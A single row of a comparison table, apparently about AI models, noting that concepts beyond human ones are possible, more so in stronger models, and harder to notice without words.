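| Concepts beyond human ones | Possible, more so in stronger models (A) | Possible, more so in stronger models (A) | Possible, and harder to notice without words (A) |
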